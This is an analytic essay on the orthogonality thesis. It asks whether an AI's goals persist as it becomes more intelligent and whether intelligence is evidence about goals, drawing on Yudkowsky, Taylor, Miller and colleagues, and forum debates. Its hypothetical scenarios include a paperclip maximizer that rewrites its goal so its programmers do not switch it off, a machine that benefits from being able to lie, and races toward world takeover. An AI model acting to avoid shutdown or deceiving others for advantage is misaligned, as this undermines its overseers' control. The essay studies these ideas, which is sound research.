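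Whether a goal can survive gains in intelligence matters for any machine that starts out weak and grows stronger by learning, being retrained or rewriting its own program. If the goal survives, the machine's makers can settle it while the machine is still weak enough for them to examine and correct. Otherwise, a careful choice at the start may have little effect on the goal the machine ends up with.

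### One agent at two levels

The notation π ⇝ π′ means that agent π can become agent π′, where a successor that π builds counts as a later version of π. As before, the formulas here formalize claims that people have made in words.

| Name | Claim | Rendering |
|---|---|---|
| Upscalability | If an agent with some goal is possible, so is a significantly more intelligent one with that goal | ∀U ∀n: U ∈ S(n) → ∃m ≥ n + d: U ∈ S(m) |
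| Possible preservation | For every goal, some agent can climb from any level to any higher one and keep the goal throughout | ∀U ∀n ∀m > n ∃π, π′: π is at n, π′ is at m, and π ⇝ π′ with goal U at every step |
| Universal preservation | Every agent that becomes more intelligent keeps its goal | ∀π, π′: if π ⇝ π′ and π′ is more intelligent, they have the same goal |
| Instability | Some goal is possible at every level, but no agent can keep it while climbing | ∃U: U ∈ S(n) for every n, but no π ⇝ π′ leads upwards with goal U at every step |

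The commenter who proposed upscalability on Armstrong's 2012 draft thought the draft was really defending it. The number d stands for "significantly", and it has to be fixed because if each gain could be half the size of the one before, an agent's successors could rise from level 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and so on forever without reaching level 2. Even with a fixed d, upscalability compares two agents that may be unrelated. Engineers might build both from scratch, with no way to turn one into the other.

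Universal preservation is false, because trainers can replace a machine's goal while improving its abilities. The serious dispute is over whether possible preservation or instability is correct, and how often real agents would keep their goals.

Another commenter on the draft argued that an efficient agent with a bad goal may be possible but unstable: if its design allows even slight drift, the agent soon moves to the "right goal system". The commenter thought opponents of orthogonality need only this claim in practice, since a dangerous AI could then come only from deliberate effort, not from bugs or ignorance. Armstrong replied that he would address such arguments once the foundations were strong, and would see whether he could work value drift into the paper.

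The commenter's reassuring conclusion requires both that goals are unstable and that they drift toward good ones. The first doesn't establish the second, just as knowing that a pencil balanced on its point is unstable doesn't tell us which way it will fall. If goals drifted in all directions, bugs would be as dangerous as before. The commenter gave no mechanism that would make goals drift toward good ones.

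### Gandhi and the pill

The main argument for preservation is that an intelligent agent will protect its own goal. In Yudkowsky's example, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi knows what the pill does and refuses it, because he expects that taking it would lead him to commit murder, which his current values oppose. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer won't rewrite itself to promote the welfare of sapient life, because it expects that this would result in fewer paperclips.

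As a rule, an agent with goal U accepts a change c to itself only if

E[U | c] ≥ E[U | no change],

where E is the expected value and U is the agent's present goal on both sides. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 paperclips a day and has 100 days left. If it keeps its goal, it expects 100,000 paperclips. If it switches to promoting welfare after the first day, it expects 1,000, and all the welfare it would promote on the other 99 days adds nothing to that number.

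According to Yudkowsky, a similar argument doesn't protect an agent's beliefs. An agent that thinks the sky is green expects a version of itself that thinks the sky is blue to be mistaken, which might seem to be a reason to refuse to change its mind. But the agent also knows that a sensor would give different readings under a green sky and a blue one, so it expects to do better if it looks and believes what it sees. It has no similar reason to make its desire for paperclips depend on a sensor, because it doesn't expect this to lead to more paperclips. This is a good reply to Taylor's suggestion that an agent which revises its beliefs about the aliens' payments should also revise its values.

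The argument assumes that the agent can foresee how its choices will change it. Gandhi would take the pill if he mistook it for an aspirin. An agent that spends a year learning physics may change in ways it neither chose nor predicted, and refusing pills whose effects it knows would not prevent this. The agent must also know its own goal well enough to recognise which successors share it. A planner that stores its goal in a dedicated slot could compare that slot with a successor's, but a neural network would have to interpret its own weights. Finally, the agent must be able to refuse changes, since a machine that objects to retraining may be retrained anyway.

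Even an agent that meets all these conditions may risk losing its goal. Suppose a paperclip maximizer expects to make a million paperclips as it is. An upgrade would let it make ten million, but with a 20% chance that the new version won't want paperclips and will make none. The expected output with the upgrade is eight million, so the agent accepts. If it keeps getting the same tenfold offer, it will keep accepting for as long as it still wants paperclips. After ten upgrades, the chance that it still does is 0.8^10, or about 11%. An agent can therefore choose what best serves U at every step and still be unlikely to end up with U.

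A more cautious agent would refuse every upgrade it couldn't verify, but then it might never become very intelligent. A commenter on Yudkowsky's page makes the more general point that the pill argument shows agents will try to keep their preferences, but doesn't show they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. Possible preservation requires that an agent can keep its preferences and also become arbitrarily powerful.

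An agent's incentive to preserve its goal does not help it recover from an accidental change to that goal. If an error turns U into a slightly different goal U′, the new version will defend U′ as firmly as the old one defended U, so small errors add up. If each of 1,000 revisions has a 0.1% chance of changing the goal unnoticed, the original goal has about a 37% chance of surviving them all. If thorough checking reduces the risk to one in a million per revision, that chance rises to 99.9%. How long a goal lasts therefore depends on how reliably the agent copies it, which is an engineering question. The calculation is the same whether the goal is kindness or making paperclips.

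### What the formal work covers

The simplest formulas for ideal agents leave out self-modification, so they don't rule out that reflection pushes every agent towards one goal. Research on "tiling agents" addresses this by studying agents that approve of successors built on the same pattern as themselves. An agent that acts only on what it can prove has trouble approving a successor that reasons exactly as it does, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

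By early 2017, according to Yudkowsky, researchers had described agents that reason about themselves, are uncertain about mathematics and keep their preferences when they self-modify. None of the specifications restricts the choice of utility function, U. This supports the claim that an ideally designed agent could keep its goal as it becomes more intelligent, and it is evidence against the idea that reflection must favour one goal.

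The computing time these agents need grows roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the propositions they consider. If it were exactly 2^(2^s) steps for size s, going from s = 5 to s = 10 would raise it from about 4 billion steps to about 10^308. A critic can therefore still hold that only some goals remain stable in agents that could run on real computers. Yudkowsky points out that there is no known reason why only kind goals should have efficient versions, and this applies here too. He adds that such a critic may have to retreat as researchers find more efficient designs.

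According to Yudkowsky, Christiano gives some weight to the possibility that only some goals can be stable under reflection in powerful agents with limited resources, and that human-friendly goals may not be among them. An agent that retrains parts of itself needs some way to check the results, and it may be able to check only goals that are direct functions of its sensory data. If so, the agent would preserve a goal such as keeping a sensor reading high, but not goals such as being kind or making paperclips.

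### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goal?

According to the pill argument, an agent that gives up a goal makes a mistake by its own standards. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue against the claim that any rational agent will tend to preserve its goals because doing so makes it better at achieving them.

Southan and colleagues distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. Philosophers usually call the first instrumental rationality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes it in nearly the same words. Southan and colleagues argue that the case for goal preservation fails because it appeals only to means-rationality, and an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby neglect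 a required means to any goal it has.

A critic in the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* tests this on a simplified version of one of the paper's cases. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and the wall will stay unfinished. She knows this but doesn't press the button. She paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and stops on the second, when she no longer has it. So she never seems to neglect the means to a goal she has at the time.

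The critic replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press, because she still wants a blue wall then and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting one. The paper anticipates this reply. It accepts that an agent normally violates means-rationality by ensuring that it will later lack the means it needs, as Marian would if she burned her only ladder on the first evening. But it makes an exception where the means is the goal itself, because a blue wall is no longer Marian's goal by the time the wall goes unpainted. The critic answers that an agent is means-irrational if it doesn't take the necessary means, whether or not it still has the goal when the failure comes.

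The two sides score Marian's choice differently. If the score is 1 for a blue wall and 0 otherwise, pressing the button scores 1 and not pressing scores 0. If the score is the number of times Marian fails at a goal she has at the time, both choices score 0 and she has no reason to press. A utility function that rates outcomes works the first way, because it depends on whether the wall is blue, whatever Marian has come to want. An agent that maximizes such a function will therefore protect it unless changing it would lead to outcomes the current function rates higher, and the timing objection doesn't apply to that agent.

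Another participant puts a related contrast in symbols. Let V_0 be how the agent values states of the world now, V_t how it values them at time t, and s_t the state at that time. One kind of agent maximizes E[Σ V_0(s_t)], so it judges the whole future by its present goal. Another maximizes E[Σ V_t(s_t)], so it judges each moment by the goal it will have then. Suppose an agent that values paperclips can make 10 on each of two days, or make 10 on the first day and then switch to a goal that gives every state a score of 1,000. The first kind of agent keeps its goal, because switching would lower its total from 20 to 10. The second kind switches, because that raises its total from 20 to 1,010.

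| How the agent judges the future | Keeps its goal | Switches |
|---|---|---|
| By its present goal | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| By the goal it will have at each time | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 |

The agent in the second row wants to switch at once to the easiest goal it can find. A participant in the discussion compares the timing argument to a theorem about such "hedonistic" agents by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter. As the participant summarizes their work on self-modification, an agent resists changes to its goal if it evaluates the future by its current goal. Miller and colleagues would describe the hedonistic agent differently. They say that if a machine tampers with its internal record of progress instead of making progress, we were mistaken about its goal, which was always a high number in that record.

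Southan replies that his argument isn't about hedonistic agents. He claims only that abandoning a goal doesn't dissatisfy anything, even if it satisfies nothing. This would require an agent with no preference between keeping its goal and dropping it. One participant says that attempts to formalise that kind of indifference have so far been unsatisfactory. Another doubts that something an agent could drop so easily is a goal at all, because having a goal normally includes wanting to achieve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes a suggestion that would support this doubt, that having a desire or an intention partly consists in some tendency towards instrumental rationality. Southan prefers to count as a goal anything that an agent pursues for its own sake, since a superintelligence may not care about things the way humans do.

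He grants that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and he doesn't predict that AIs will abandon theirs. He also finds it plausible that we will build machines that protect their goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality alone. If he is right, a rational agent can either keep its goal or drop it, so we can't infer from rationality that every superintelligence will keep its goal, but one still could.

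The discussion also revealed a gap in the pill argument that doesn't depend on any unusual view of goals. An agent has no reason to protect a part of its goal that it expects never to affect its choices. Suppose a machine wants to make paperclips without killing anyone, and sees no way that killing would ever help. It would then see no loss, by its present goal, in dropping the condition against killing. If it has overlooked a way that killing would help, its goal will no longer rule that out.

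### Changing a goal because others can see it

Everyone in the dispute about timing agrees that an agent may change its goal when the change serves its current goal. Miller and colleagues argue that this will happen often among agents that can observe one another. They take the idea from Stephen Omohundro, who wrote that a machine would want to modify its utility function in three situations: when it prefers the function to have a particular form, when storing the function uses substantial resources, or when the change would improve its dealings with others.

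They begin with a story in which a paperclip maximizer of human-level intelligence realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but both sides know it would break the promise as soon as it was safe. It therefore rewrites itself to give their wishes and paperclips equal weight, because it expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off. It also makes its code easier to read, so that they can check the change. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips when it later becomes powerful enough to do so.

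Miller and colleagues describe a simpler case, bargaining, though they don't calculate the result in paperclips. The machine and a rival have to divide $100, and both get nothing if they can't agree. Suppose they would normally split it evenly, the rival cares only about money, and each dollar buys the machine enough wire for ten paperclips. The machine's present goal, U, is to maximize the number of paperclips. It could adopt U′, which is the same except for an enormous penalty for accepting less than $80. A rival who sees U′ will settle for $20, since the alternative is nothing. A rival who doesn't see it will hold out for $50, the machine will refuse, and both will get nothing.

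| Paperclips made | Rival can see the machine's goal | Rival can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps U | 500 | 500 |
| Changes to U′ | 800 | 0 |

If the rival sees the goal with probability q, changing the goal yields 800q paperclips on average, so the machine should change it when q is above 5/8. The machine judges the change by U, as in the pill argument. The same rule therefore supports preserving goals in some circumstances and changing them in others.

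Miller and colleagues could have called this an exception to the rule that agents protect their goals. They call it a violation of orthogonality because the choice depends on intelligence. A duller machine would never think of adopting U′ and would keep U. Their two versions of the thesis can be rendered as

strong: ∀U ∀n ∀E: goal U and level n are compatible in environment E;

weak: ∀U ∀n ∃E: goal U and level n are compatible in environment E.

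A single environment in which a sufficiently intelligent machine gives up U refutes the strong version. Refuting the weak version requires a goal and a level of intelligence that are incompatible in every environment. The bargaining game doesn't provide that, because the same machine keeps U if the rival can't see its goal, or if the machine is powerful enough to take the $100 without bargaining. Even in the game, a machine with goal U exists at the higher level of intelligence until it rewrites itself, so the game counts against goal preservation more than against the existence of such a machine.

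The outcome changes if both sides can adopt the 80% rule. Two agents with the rule get nothing from each other, while two without it get $50 each. If every agent adopts the rule with a probability of 60%, those with it average 0.4 × $80 = $32, and those without it average 0.6 × $20 + 0.4 × $50 = $32, so nobody gains by switching. Everyone then averages less than the $50 they would get if no one could adopt the rule, and 36% of meetings end with no deal. Both kinds of agent also remain in the population permanently. Miller and colleagues use "Aggressive" and "Passive" utility functions to reach the same conclusion, that agents needn't all end up with the same goal when the best goal depends on what goals others have.

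Honesty isn't always an advantage either. In another of their games, the machine defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If attackers know that the machine can't lie, its silence reveals a weak castle, which they destroy, while they leave a strong one alone. If they know that it can lie, they can't tell which kind it is and only raid the fields. If a destroyed castle counts as a loss of 100 and a raid as a loss of 10, the honest machine loses 50 on average and the machine that can lie loses 10. Other agents do create pressure, then, but its direction depends on the game.

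Miller and colleagues expect machines' goals to nearly converge in one extreme environment. Many machines with the same technology compete, without coordinating, for the resources they need to survive, and a slight disadvantage is fatal. Let p be the share of a machine's utility function that it devotes to influencing others, with 1 − p left for its original goal. If a higher p always brings more resources, each machine has to raise p to keep up, and p approaches 1. The machines could agree on a ceiling, but each would run the risk that others were cheating, perhaps in ways that only a favoured neighbour could see. The result is only as likely as the demanding conditions it requires.

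A series of changes can also work against the original goal even though each change makes sense when the agent makes it. In another of their stories, a paperclip maximizer allies itself with a thumbtack maximizer, and both adopt a goal that gives half its weight to each product. They then meet a stronger machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and demands that they do the same. Suppose war would leave 40 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks, while submission would bring 200 thumbtacks and no paperclips. Under the mixed goal, war is worth 40 and submission is worth 100, so they submit, although under the paperclip maximizer's original goal war would be worth 40 and submission nothing.

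As a remedy, Miller and colleagues suggest that the first change include a clause against any later change that would be worse by the original standard. They think the weight on paperclips would then probably never fall to zero. But allies have less reason to trust a machine whose new goal is still constrained by its old one, and they will also suspect a hidden mechanism that switches the old goal back on. A machine could carry such a mechanism without knowing it. It would then want paperclips at the beginning and the end but not in between, which is why the rendering of possible preservation requires goal U at every step.

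### When the theory changes under the goal

Taylor argues that gains in intelligence can also undermine the terms in which a goal is expressed, leaving it unclear what U means. A utility function is most naturally defined over an ontology, a theory of what exists. More intelligent agents develop more realistic ontologies, so the terms of the old goal may have no counterpart in the new ontology. She thinks paperclips are most natural to care about at about the human level of intelligence and increasingly odd to care about above it.

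A machine might start with a theory of the world that contains solid objects, including paperclips, and a goal of having as many paperclips as possible. It might then learn a physics that contains only fields, with no solid objects, no sharp boundary between a paperclip's wire and the air, and nothing in the equations labelled "paperclip".

The standard reply is that the machine can translate. Let f be a rule that takes each state of the world as the new theory describes it and gives the matching state in the old theory. The new utility function is then

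U_new(w) = U_old(f(w)).

If a pattern in the fields is what the machine used to call a paperclip, the translation f maps that pattern to the old concept, and the machine keeps making paperclips with a better understanding of what they are. People likewise keep buying paperclips after learning that steel is mostly empty space. The translation is exact when the new theory only adds detail to the old one, as when a map of a house gains furniture but keeps the same rooms and doors.

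Taylor objects that when physics really changes, the new theory contradicts the old one in places, as relativity contradicts Newton, so any translation has to distort something. Several translations may then fit every case the machine has met but disagree about others. Suppose one rule counts any piece of metal in the right shape as a paperclip, and another also requires that it can hold ten sheets of paper. The rules agree about every paperclip in every office. But a tonne of iron makes about a million ordinary paperclips weighing a gram each, or about 10^22 tiny ones of a million atoms each, and the tiny ones count only under the first rule. A machine that can arrange atoms will therefore do very different things under the two rules.

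The pill argument gives no way to choose between these translations. It assumes the machine judges each option by U_old, but U_old has no values for states in the new theory until the machine has a translation. One could look for the translation that distorts least, but this requires a measure of distortion, and Taylor thinks choosing one is more like having a preference than following a rule of rationality. This is her best argument against preservation, because it applies even to an agent that wants above all to keep its goal.

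Taylor's argument is narrower than she suggests. Both rules leave the machine wanting paperclips in some sense, and neither leads it towards kindness or what other agents want. A designer who foresaw the problem could also include a translation rule in the original goal. The machine would then apply that goal to new facts, provided the rule covered the theories it later discovered. One commenter replied that Taylor's failure to find a satisfactory general method is weak evidence that none exists, and she says she would change her mind if someone found one.

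Some goals may have nothing to translate into. Miller and colleagues mention a machine whose goal is to get as many souls as possible into heaven, and which then discovers that there is no heaven. A faithful translation of the goal scores every possible world at zero, so no action is better than any other. The machine still formally has its goal, but the goal no longer guides its actions.

### Symmetries

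Taylor also argues that thinking changes values by revealing symmetries among the things an agent cares about. People who have thought hard about some counterintuitive moral views are more likely to accept them than people who haven't. Someone who cares about suffering nearby may notice that distance makes no relevant difference, and begin to care about suffering far away. Taylor sees no good way to describe this as a change in beliefs while values stay fixed, and expects a superintelligence to find many more symmetries than we have.

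Her description of people is convincing, but it isn't clear that the argument carries over to a machine with a fully specified U. Suppose a machine values only paperclips that coil clockwise. It discovers that the laws of nature it relies on work equally well for the mirror image, and that its preference is in that sense arbitrary. With wire for 100,000 paperclips, it can make all of them clockwise or treat both kinds alike and make 50,000 of each. The second plan is worth half as much by its present goal, so it makes them all clockwise. There is no inconsistency for anyone to exploit, because a utility function may give different values to two outcomes that are mirror images.

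A machine would adopt the symmetry if it also wanted not to be arbitrary, or if its goal left the value of the other kind open. Many people seem to be in that position. One commenter on Armstrong's draft doubts that people have goals in the sense of an ordering over well-defined outcomes, and suggests that evolved agents might get real goals only by doing philosophy. Taylor adds that people can switch between calling themselves selfish and calling themselves altruistic without changing their behavior much.

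For such agents it may be wrong to ask whether a goal survives gains in intelligence, because they had no complete goal at the start. We can always say afterwards that a person wanted "whatever I would endorse after reflection" all along. This is legitimate if the person's earlier choices already showed it. An agent can have a conditional goal and change its behaviour when it learns which condition holds. Miller and colleagues describe a machine that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false, and that doesn't need to change its utility function when it finds the proof. But if we write the conditions only after seeing what the agent ended up wanting, we can credit any agent with a constant goal, just as we could credit the brick with perfect skill. To test whether a goal is preserved, we have to specify U before the agent becomes more intelligent.

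## The statistical reading: whether intelligence is evidence about goals

A goal can be possible at every level of intelligence, and can survive every upgrade, and still be so rare that no one ever meets an agent that has it. The statistical reading is about how common goals are. Its claim is that learning how intelligent an agent is tells us little or nothing about what it wants. A rendering in symbols is

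P(goal is U | level is n) = P(goal is U), for every U and n,

where the bar means "given". If the equation holds, goals and intelligence are statistically independent. Replacing = with ≈ allows for "little" as well as "nothing".

Neither probability has a value until someone says which agents the equation covers and how much each of them counts. The existence reading didn't need this, because one paperclip maximizer shows that such machines are possible, however unusual it is. Here are three imaginary populations of 100 agents each:

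| Population | Dull, wants paperclips | Dull, wants human welfare | Bright, wants paperclips | Bright, wants human welfare | All agents that want welfare | Bright agents that want welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 49 | 1 | 1 | 49 | 50% | 98% |
| Evenly mixed | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50% |
| Lopsided | 1 | 49 | 1 | 49 | 98% | 98% |

Every pairing of goal and intelligence exists in all three populations, but in the linked one, intelligence is strong evidence about goals. Before we know how intelligent an agent is, we should think it equally likely to want paperclips or welfare, and after learning that it is highly intelligent, we should be 98% sure that it wants welfare. Learning this removes about 0.86 bits of our initial 1 bit of uncertainty, whereas in the other two populations it removes none.

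The lopsided population satisfies the equation exactly, although 98 of its 100 agents want the same thing. Independence therefore means only that knowing an agent's intelligence doesn't help us predict its goals. The agents' goals can still be similar and easy to predict.

Independence is also a stricter condition than zero correlation. Suppose we score agents from −1 (hostile to people) through 0 (indifferent) to 1 (friendly). Every dull agent scores 0, while half the bright agents score 1 and the other half score −1. The average score is 0 at both levels of intelligence, so the correlation is zero. But learning that an agent is bright would still teach us a great deal about its goals, since no bright agent is indifferent to people.

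### Which agents count

One option is to count every possible program and give shorter ones more weight, as Legg and Hutter did for environments. In the discussion of description length, one goal took 1,700 fewer bits to add to a design than another because it shared concepts with the design. If each extra bit halves a program's weight, agents with the first goal are 2^1,700 times as common as agents with the second, or about 10^512 times. A design built on other concepts might reverse the ratio. Intelligence would then be evidence about goals if highly intelligent designs tend to be built on the same concepts.

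Taylor makes a similar point in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, where she finds Bostrom's phrase "could in principle" ambiguous. The phrase may mean only that an agent exists for each combination of intelligence and goal, even though some combinations are much more natural and statistically likely than others.

However, nobody builds machines by picking programs at random. The relevant population for predicting what a company will build is whatever its training method tends to produce, which depends on the data and the company's aims. For predicting the distant future, it may be whatever survives competition. A commenter on *Beliefs Are Chosen to Serve Goals* proposes asking for the probability of a set of values given an agent's environment and development. The commenter's example is an agent whose whole world is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well by cooperating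 but each can gain by cheating. The commenter suggests that agents in that world would converge on valuing cooperation. But even that environment doesn't guarantee cooperation, because endless mutual cheating is also a stable way to play the game.

### What people take the thesis to mean

The Effective Altruism Forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* complains that advocates of AI safety slide between three claims:

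1. Almost any motivation can in theory go with high intelligence, so AI won't necessarily be friendly.
2. There is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly, so caution is wise until we can be very confident that it won't be.
3. Intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship, so aligning AI with human interests is extremely unlikely to succeed.

According to the post, the first claim is trivially easy to defend, the second is plausible but needs its own evidence, and the third is much harder to defend. The post says that people argue for the first and then act as if they had established one of the others. Armstrong's phrase "extremely little constraint" makes this mistake easier because it is ambiguous.

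The post reports two small polls on how common the confusion is. In the first, 14 of 16 respondents said that the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and final goals. Someone then pointed out that some of them might have read "no relationship" as "neither logically implies the other". In the second, reworded poll, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. But an early comment had called the absence of any statistical relationship "clearly false", which may have put people off that answer.

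The polls are too small to support firm conclusions. If the 16 had been a random sample, the true share could still plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 98%. The two results differ so much that chance is an unlikely explanation, so the wording or the early comment probably made the difference. The post gives a suitably wide estimate that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who know the thesis take it as a claim of independence.

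Defenders reply that the thesis was always about which agents are possible, not which are likely. One adds that full independence would be an extreme claim, because superintelligences would then be as likely as people to have goals based on confused ideas such as souls or phlogiston (a substance early chemists thought escaped from burning things). Another says the claim that competition makes every goal equally likely is trivially false.

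This reply is correct about what Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote, but anyone who gives it can't also use the thesis as evidence that AI will probably have bad goals. One commenter on the post borrows a comparison from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, that cars could in principle have any goals, but we can infer almost nothing from this about the cars we will see on the road.

### From many possible goals to probable misalignment

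People often support the third claim with a counting argument. They argue that only a tiny fraction of the vast number of possible goals are compatible with human survival, so a superintelligent machine will almost certainly have one of the others. The post quotes a version from Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. He asks why we should expect to hit such a small target in such a large space unless we have a specific reason to think we are aiming at it.

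Besides the two premises about numbers, the conclusion needs a premise about the process that gives the machine its goal, namely that the process doesn't favour the compatible goals by enough to make up for their rarity. Suppose there are a million possible goals, and ten of them are compatible with human survival. If all are equally likely, the probability that a machine has a compatible goal is 1 in 100,000. If training makes each of the ten a million times as likely as each of the others, the probability is about 91%, even though the number of compatible goals is the same.

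Independence can't serve as the missing premise. If goals and intelligence are independent, superintelligent machines have the same mix of goals as less intelligent ones. So if most of the machines we build before then have harmless goals, independence implies that most superintelligent machines will too. A pessimist who argues by counting possible goals needs machines' goals to be widely scattered among them, and one who thinks that present machines are mostly harmless needs harmful goals to be more common among more intelligent machines.

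One participant in the discussion of a summary of *Orthogonality is expensive* gives a better version of the argument, in which a machine starts with a useful goal instead of one picked at random by training. The goal then shifts slightly as the machine becomes more intelligent. On this view, human-compatible goals form a thin thread through a space with a huge number of dimensions, so almost any shift moves the goal off the thread.

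The strength of this version depends on how wide the range of safe goals is. Suppose a goal has 1,000 separate features, and each independently has a 99% chance of coming out right. If all 1,000 have to be right, the goal is safe about once in 23,000 attempts. If 950 are enough, it is almost always safe. The participant agrees that the argument assumes a narrow range and would fail if human values were "rather large and fuzzily full-dimensional". Someone else in the discussion objects that a misaligned AI needn't be fatal, since one that wanted above all to shut itself down would be no threat to humanity.

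Miles can still fairly ask for a specific reason to expect a good goal. The post offers several possible reasons and describes one as perhaps the most important: nearly all developers want their machines to be compatible with people, so most machines will be if that is about as easy to arrange as anything else. As in the lopsided population, this would make good goals common, but no more common among intelligent machines than among others, so intelligence would not be evidence about goals.

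### Designs that are cheap to run

Learning methods are one possible connection between intelligence and goals. *Orthogonality is expensive* is about orthogonality at runtime, which means that a single machine can switch between goals while it operates. The essay distinguishes this from orthogonality in design, which means that people can build a machine for any goal.

A machine with full orthogonality at runtime keeps its world model, reward function and planner separate, so we can replace the reward function without changing the rest. A network that has learned a policy directly from reward lacks this flexibility but needs less computation to make each decision.

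The loss of flexibility can extend from the policy to the network's knowledge of the world. If a network learns about the world only through reward, as in the early deep Q-learning systems, it represents only what matters to that reward. A network that learns to make paperclips may represent the stiffness of wire in detail and ignore its colour. Changing its goal to making attractive jewellery would then require new knowledge as well as a new policy. The essay places full orthogonality at one end of a trade-off curve between generality and efficiency, and says that the slope of the curve will determine whether we get a few general systems or many specialised ones.

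If specialised systems outcompete general ones, a machine's abilities will be good evidence about what its makers trained it to do. A network that plays Go brilliantly and can do nothing else almost certainly learned from a reward for winning at Go. This evidence comes much more from the kind of ability than from its level. A specialised Go network and an equally strong specialised chess network have different objectives, and knowing only how strong they are wouldn't help us tell which is which.

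Readers of the essay objected that the thesis is about what is possible, and its author agreed that "well factoredness" might be a better name for the subject. Another reader pointed out that foundation models, the large general networks behind current chatbots, have a limited orthogonality at runtime. They are good at pursuing any goal that is plausible given their training data, which roughly means any goal a person might have. The reader thought this was most true before developers add training that rewards outcomes, and guessed that some of it remains afterward. If so, a foundation model's ability is little evidence about which human goal it will pursue in a given conversation, but strong evidence that it is unlikely to pursue a goal no human would have.

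### Goals that survive competition

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that competition links intelligence to goals. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible but denies "empirical orthogonality", the claim that dull goals like paperclips remain a plausible result of realistic training, self-modification and competition. It argues that when agents improve themselves and compete in rich environments, those whose goals involve becoming more intelligent and keeping their options open have a systematic advantage, though it doesn't expect the winners to be kind.

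*Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, an earlier essay, argues more simply that an AI that doesn't spend resources making useless paperclips would gradually become better at existing than AIs that do, and would eventually displace them.

A small overhead can matter because growth compounds. Suppose agents that want only to grow expand by 10% per period, and paperclip maximizers that start at the same size expand by 9.9%. After 1,000 periods the first group is about 2.5 times as large as the second, and after 10,000 periods about 8,900 times. In Christiano's race to take over the world, a 5% disadvantage lowered a project's chance of winning by only two percentage points, because luck has a large effect on a single race. Over a long series of races, luck tends to average out while the disadvantage accumulates.

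The result depends on the gap in growth rates lasting. If the gap stayed at 0.1 percentage points for the first 100 periods and then halved every 100 periods, the ratio would never exceed about 1.2. A patient paperclip maximizer could also put everything into growth and make no paperclips until its rivals were gone. It would then avoid the overhead described in the earlier essay and bear only the subtler burdens of having a paperclip goal at all, such as translating the goal into new theories and guarding it against change. Nobody has measured these burdens.

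Competition may also end early. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that the strongest objection is lock-in, where an agent with a dull goal wins once and then prevents any rival from arising. It answers that the winner would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and anticipate threats it can't fully model, all of which reward intelligence. In the discussion, its author compares such a winner to the British Empire, which dominated its world and then stagnated and broke up. The comparison is weak because no empire has eliminated all its rivals. Also, an agent that needs intelligence to stay in power doesn't have to want intelligence for its own sake.

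Other critics doubt that selection favours intelligence. One notes that ants are enormously successful, and that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might outcompete a few clever ones. Another argues that thinking uses energy, so selection removes any intelligence that doesn't bring in at least as much energy as it uses. Once there are no new sources of energy to discover, the winners might be locust-like probes that copy themselves and are just clever enough to spread through space and consume what they find. The essay's author answers that ants aren't competing with us for control, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. Defenders add that the most intelligent species on Earth has so far captured the most resources. That is true, but it is a single case from a period when intelligence was still opening up new resources.

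Even if the selection argument is right, it may not make intelligence evidence about goals. If competition leaves only agents that want to grow, both clever and simple ones, then P(goal is growth) is 1 at every level of intelligence and the independence equation holds. Intelligence is evidence about goals only if different goals survive at different levels, for example if simple agents that only copy themselves live alongside clever ones that want to understand the universe.

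According to the essay, its argument would be weaker if increasingly capable models kept their literal training targets through large changes in how they understand the world, or if agents that sought intelligence routinely lost to agents with rigid, narrow goals in complex environments.

### What evolution and text tie together

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen connects intelligence and values through the problem of relevance. An animal that bites into a bitter berry spits it out. This reaction stands in for natural selection, since it rejects a poisonous berry before the berry can kill the animal. Heylighen, following the psychologist Donald Campbell, calls such mechanisms "vicarious selectors". They are values, and they also direct attention to the few features of a situation that matter.

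According to Heylighen, every intelligent agent needs a filter of this kind. A game of chess with 30 options at each of 60 turns has 30^60 possible sequences of moves, or about 4 × 10^88, which is far too many to check. A language model that writes 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10^2,000 possible answers. He argues that an agent with a single utility function and no other values would have to evaluate every possibility, so it could never act intelligently in the real world.

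The chess figure also shows what is wrong with this step, because chess programs play far better than people without examining anything like 10^88 sequences. They judge which positions are promising, and those judgments filter for relevance to winning and contain no ethics. A paperclip maximizer would similarly need to judge well what is relevant to paperclips. Heylighen's argument rules out a planner that checks everything, but no defender of the thesis needs a realistic agent to plan that way, and the argument doesn't establish which final goal the filter has to serve.

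Heylighen's argument about language models is stronger. They learn to continue text that people wrote, and that text reflects people's values as well as their knowledge, so a machine that acquires one from it also acquires the other. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model is far more likely to continue with "evil" than with an endorsement. Heylighen says that if a user asks for a system that maximizes paperclip production, there is zero chance that the model will suggest using human flesh as raw material.

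This is a good reason to expect a correlation among machines that learn from human writing. Zero is too low a figure, because training on a narrow task has made models give malicious answers to unrelated questions. A model can also learn what people value without sharing those values, since predicting human writing well includes predicting what villains say and do. The argument doesn't show how further training, or a different source of knowledge, would affect the correlation.

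### Measurements on language models

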